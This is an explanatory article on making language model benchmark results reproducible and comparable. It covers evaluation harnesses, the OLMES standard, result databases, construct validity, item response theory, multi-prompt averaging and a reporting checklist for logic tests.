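A combined benchmark fixes the datasets, but two research groups can still run the same dataset in different ways. For example, LLaMA 65B, a 2023 model from Meta, scored 63.7% in one published evaluation and 48.8% in another on the general-knowledge test MMLU. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to the use of different evaluation programs.

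### Shared evaluation programs

An evaluation program builds the prompts, sends them to the model and scores the replies. One such program, the research group EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, has a default prompt, examples and scoring rule for each benchmark. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains how the Harness's developers choose these defaults. They first look for a procedure that model developers agree on, then for clear official code, then for agreement among people who test models. A paper that names the task and the program version gives readers most of what they need to repeat the test. The Harness can also save every reply, and it reports a standard error by default.

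HELM, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), puts datasets into one format and reaches models from different companies through one interface. CRFM's *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022) lists standardisation as one of three elements of a good evaluation, alongside broad coverage and the use of several measures. HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to CRFM's documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

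A third program, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, divides an evaluation into a dataset, a "solver" that produces the answers and a scorer that marks them. A "solver" in this sense can be a single call to a model or an agent that uses tools over many turns. Researchers could change one part and keep the others, which would help with disputes like the one between Logic-LM and LINC.

These programs remove unreported differences in set-up, but only among groups that use the same program with the same settings. Biderman and colleagues describe a 2023 comparison in which HELM, the Harness and the original MMLU code gave the same models different scores and ranked them differently. Experts also disagree about the right defaults. Biderman and colleagues say an MMLU score should be the average over all questions, and that giving the 57 subjects equal weight instead can change it by several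 points. OLMES, a rival standard, gives the subjects equal weight.

### A documented standard

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) specifies every step of evaluation for ten multiple-choice benchmarks and gives a reason for each decision. The prompts have fixed wording and five hand-picked examples, whose correct answers are spread evenly across the answer letters. For most of the larger datasets, a fixed random seed selects the same 1,000 questions each time.

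OLMES also covers how to pose and score multiple-choice questions, which many papers leave out. A program can show the model lettered options and read off its letter, or show only the question and compare how likely the model is to continue with the text of each option. On the school science test ARC-Challenge, Meta reported 78.6% for Llama 3 8B with letters, while a public leaderboard listed 60.2% without them, both with 25 examples in the prompt.

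Without letters, an option with unusual wording is at a disadvantage, because the model rarely writes such words at all. For three benchmarks, OLMES corrects for this by ranking the options by

ln( *P*(*a* | *q*) / *P*(*a* | *u*) ),

where *P*(*a* | *q*) is the probability of option *a* after the question and *P*(*a* | *u*) is its probability after the bare word "Answer:". "Whirlpool bath" can then beat "bathtub" if the question raises its probability more.

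Neither method suits every model. Many weak models do no better than guessing when choosing a letter, while Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% without them. Gu and colleagues therefore run both methods and keep the better score. Running both doubles the work, and two models in the same table may have been scored by different methods. OLMES covers only multiple-choice questions, has no chain-of-thought prompts and was designed for base models, so a logic test of a reasoning model could follow its principles but not its exact set-up.

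### An assessor for reasoning agents

Many recent systems for logic are agents, which may call a model several times and run other programs. Connecting an agent to a new benchmark usually takes new code. In March 2026, Ni and colleagues proposed an assessor program that sends questions through a standard interface and can test any agent that supports it. The assessor enforces time limits and retries, and reads the final label by a fixed rule. For each question it records the correct label, the agent's label, the time taken and any failure, classed as a timeout, a program error or an unreadable reply.

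They used it to compare two agents on 203 FOLIO questions, both running Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature 0. One used chain-of-thought prompting. The other wrote a program for the symbolic solver Z3, with 60 seconds to run it and up to three attempts to get it working.

| Correct label | Questions | Chain-of-thought: correct | Z3 agent: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 73 | 65 | 66 |
| False | 61 | 27 | 47 |
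| Uncertain | 69 | 58 | 63 |
| All | 203 | 150 (73.89%) | 176 (86.70%) |

The Z3 agent answered 26 more questions correctly than the other agent, and questions labelled "false" account for 20 of that difference. The difference would be statistically significant in a paired test no matter how the two agents' errors overlap.

A shared assessor removes differences in time limits, answer extraction and the treatment of failures, but not differences in how the agents work internally. In this test, the Z3 agent could repair a failed program, while the chain-of-thought agent had no comparable way to retry. If Logic-LM were tested this way, the assessor would record its chain-of-thought fallback answers as ordinary answers. Ni and colleagues don't report how many failures of each type occurred, so readers can't tell how many of the errors were failures of reasoning.

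### A common record of results

In February 2026, the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched Every Eval Ever, a file format and public database for evaluation results from any source. It does not run tests itself. Each record has four main parts: who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores and what they mean. An optional fifth part holds the individual replies. Converters translate the output of HELM, the Harness and Inspect into this format. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. It keeps conflicting scores, such as the two for LLaMA 65B, side by side with their settings.

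Batzner and colleagues tested the format by rerunning three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and comparing the scores with the official ones question by question. They couldn't make the comparison on one benchmark because the order of the data had changed, so the same selection procedure picked different questions. On a synthetic reasoning benchmark, the Pythia model's official replies were empty and scored zero, while its new replies contained text and scored low but above zero. Anyone who saw only the official average would have assumed that Pythia had given wrong answers.

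The format can store only what someone has recorded, and most publications record very little. When Batzner and colleagues gave equal weight to each of the 31 source formats in the database, temperature and the token limit each appeared in 23% of records. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one of the few settings they consider essential for a rerun. For 180 model and benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outside group, the developers' records contained none of these settings, and the outside groups' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

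Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs have results from only one party, so nobody can tell whether a second group would get the same score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 of 181 comparisons (51.9%) differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Because the threshold does not account for sampling error, some of these differences may be due to chance, especially on small benchmarks.

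### Does the test measure what it claims to?

Two groups can follow the same procedure, get the same score and still disagree about what it means. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of language model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, screening by GPT-4o mini to 522, and a manual check to 445. A team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each remaining article.

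Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark was valid. These percentages are approximate because agreement was only moderate on the 46 articles that two people reviewed (kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement).

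Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and illustrate them with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table applies them to FOLIO.

| Recommendation | FOLIO |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Clear: whether a conclusion follows from the premises in first-order logic. But one score combines reading English with deduction. |
| Measure only that ability | Mostly: the premises include the everyday knowledge needed, but ambiguous wording still affects some answers. |
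| Use representative, checked questions | Weak: the 2026 audit found many wrong formulas and some wrong labels. |
| Explain any reuse of data | The original is new. Its cleaned versions differ, so a paper should name the version and give scores on the original too. |
| Prepare for contamination | The test set is private, but researchers mostly use the public validation set. |
| Use statistics | Essential: the validation set is too small to separate models a few points apart. |
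| Analyse errors | Informative: most questions that both LINC and chain-of-thought missed were ambiguous or faulty. |
| Justify the test's validity | Good for strict deduction, but not for induction, abduction or the arguments in law school exams. |

Following these recommendations makes it harder to present a FOLIO score as a measure of logical reasoning in general. The recommendations can also conflict. A private test set protects against contamination, but it prevents outsiders from checking the answer key, and outsiders found most of the known faults in FOLIO.

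### Item response theory

Ordinary accuracy gives every question equal weight. Item response theory, a method from psychological testing, instead estimates the ability of each model and the properties of each question together. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. For multiple-choice questions, a further term can allow for guessing.

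Suppose that model A has an ability of 1 and model B an ability of 0.

| Type of question | *b* | *a* | Model A | Model B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 1 | 95% | 88% | 7 |
| Hard | 1 | 1 | 50% | 27% | 23 |
| Medium, high discrimination | 0.5 | 3 | 82% | 18% | 64 |

Three papers that each used a different type of question would report gaps of 7, 23 and 64 points between the same two models. Item response theory can place all three results on one scale if enough models have answered questions of every type. It can also reveal possible errors in the answer key, because a question that strong models miss more often than weak ones has a negative discrimination parameter (*a*).

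The method needs data on whether each of many models answered each question correctly, but most papers publish only average scores. Once the estimates exist, later tests can be much shorter. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which analyses 192 models on more than 5,000 questions, reports predicting a model's performance from 1–3% of the questions.

The formula above assumes that every question depends on the same ability. With two abilities, *a*(θ − *b*) becomes *a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ − *d*, where *d* reflects difficulty and each question has a separate discrimination for each ability. In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 used this kind of model to examine what benchmarks measure. *BenchMIRT* covers 100 language models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten for safety. The researchers didn't specify what each benchmark was meant to measure,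 but the analysis produced two main dimensions that matched safety and general reasoning. The same two dimensions appeared each time the researchers repeated the analysis.

Some benchmarks didn't fit their usual description. BBQ, a test of social bias, depended much more on general reasoning than on safety. In one question, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book an Uber, and a model that confuses them can appear biased. In WildJailbreak, the harmful prompts were closer to the safety dimension and the harmless ones closer to general reasoning, so a single average over all the prompts mixes the two.

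BenchMIRT doesn't establish that reasoning is one ability. It finds patterns in the answers, and people name them. Two dimensions are an unsurprising result from ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks, and the six cover mathematics and science as well as logic. A similar analysis of ProofWriter, FOLIO, ReClor and a test of general knowledge would be more useful here. It could show whether reasoning from generated rules and answering exam questions depend on the same ability, and whether ReClor scores depend partly on knowledge.

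### More than one prompt

The main argument against full standardisation is that one fixed prompt can favour some models. Biderman and colleagues used the two methods that OLMES combines to test five base models on ARC-Challenge, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Without letters | With letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
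| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Mistral-7B leads Falcon-7B by 10 points in one column and by 46 in the other. On an easier set of science questions, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% without letters and 26.5% with them. Biderman and colleagues point out that if letters had been the standard, researchers might have concluded that the model's training data were worthless, when the model had only failed to learn the format. A fixed format also lets developers train for it. Some have trained their models to match the format of a popular leaderboard, which can raise a score without improving the underlying ability.

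The alternative is to run several prompts and report the average and spread of the scores. Researchers in the BigScience project built tools for this, and the Harness now includes them. In this invented example, two models answer the same logic questions under five prompts.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 79% | 81% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
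| Model B | 90% | 88% | 62% | 87% | 73% | 80% |

A paper that used only prompt 1 would put B ten points ahead, and one that used only prompt 3 would put B 19 points behind. The averages are equal, but the spread is also useful, because a company that can tune its prompt might prefer B, while one whose customers write their own prompts might prefer A.

Averaging over five prompts requires five times as many replies, and the average for B is still uncertain. B's scores have a standard deviation of about 12 points, so the standard error of the average is 12/√5, or about 5 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 37 prompts. Another design gives each question one prompt chosen at random from a large set. This estimates the same average with no more replies than an ordinary test, but it reveals less about each prompt.

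Researchers should check the scoring program before they average scores across prompts. In the earlier experiment with 12 paraphrases, nearly all the variation in Gemma 2's scores on ARC-Challenge disappeared when a judge model did the scoring, so averaging would mostly have hidden the effects of an unsuitable scoring method. In logic, the prompts must also pose the same problem. Stating the closed-world assumption can change the correct answer, so an average over prompts that state it and prompts that omit it has no clear meaning.

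Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, use both repeated runs and rewording in a procedure called RQEval. It has six measures, including accuracy, agreement among three runs, and accuracy on three rewordings of each question that the model first got right. In tests of seven models on four benchmarks, four of the six measures were strongly correlated, so they are partly redundant. The rewording measure is also flawed because a rewording that the program fails to produce counts as a wrong answer. If one of the three is missing, even a perfect model can score no more than two thirds on that question.

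### A checklist for logic evaluations

For others to compare a score on a logic test with their own, its authors need to state:

- the version of the dataset, which questions they used and any corrections to the answer key
- the task format, the permitted answers, the chance level, and whether the test follows the open-world or closed-world assumption and the prompt says so
- the exact model version, the date, and the company or software that ran it
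- the full text of every prompt, including solved examples
- the temperature, reasoning effort and token limit, and the share of replies that reached the limit
- any tools, repairs, votes or fallback answers, and how many final answers came from each
- the evaluation program and its version, the rule or judge model that read the answers, and the treatment of errors and unreadable replies
- what counts as one success, the number of questions and runs, the accuracy for each label and the margin of error
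- where readers can find the individual replies and marks.
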